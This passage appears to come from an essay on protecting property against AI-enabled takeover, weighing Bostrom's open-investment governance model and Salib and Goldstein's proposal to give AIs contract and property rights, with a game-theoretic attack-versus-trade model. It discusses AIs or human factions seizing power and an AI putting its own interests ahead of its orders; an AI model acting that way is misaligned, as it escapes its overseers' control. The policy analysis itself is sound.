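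If property is at risk because too few people have both power and a reason to protect it, one remedy is to give more people a share before any faction becomes dominant. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop the most capable AI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide.

Widespread shareholding would make foreign governments more likely to respond to a seizure. If foreigners owned half of a company worth 10 trillion dollars, they would stand to lose 5 trillion dollars, which would give their governments a strong reason to retaliate. Ownership may also change what voters want. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

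But votes restrain only a government that can lose an election, and most people have little money to invest. The company's home government could presumably also bar foreigners from owning shares, much as the United States briefly barred them from using Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Bostrom's proposal therefore looks more useful for discouraging a takeover than for protecting small shareholders after one.

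Another proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Salib and Goldstein model a contest in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Enforceable contracts would also let the two sides trade. If every trade brings each side 3, then after 1,667 trades both have gained more than they could have won by attacking.

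This simple model ignores discounting. With discounting, trades must be frequent enough, whereas Salib and Goldstein suggest that generally only more trades would be necessary. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, one trade a year is worth 30 in total, however long it goes on, and trade beats attack only if there are at least 167 trades a year. Even then, each side does better to attack if it is sure that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in six. If trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, the side would have to be almost certain that the other will keep the peace.

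Rights for AIs might protect human owners against AIs with goals of their own, if trade stays valuable or the AIs fear for their property. These rights would do much less to protect owners against a human faction. If the faction's AIs did whatever it told them, their savings would in effect belong to the faction. Assadi similarly agreed with Filan that his own proposal would be pointless if people could be sure of controlling AIs' goals for ever. He supports it partly because he expects AIs' values to drift.

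Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights from AIs, including the right to improve themselves, because an AI that suddenly became much stronger might no longer find the bargain worth keeping. An AI that refused to rob human owners because it feared for its own savings could be a serious obstacle to a faction. It would also be putting its own interests ahead of its orders, which developers are trying hard to prevent.
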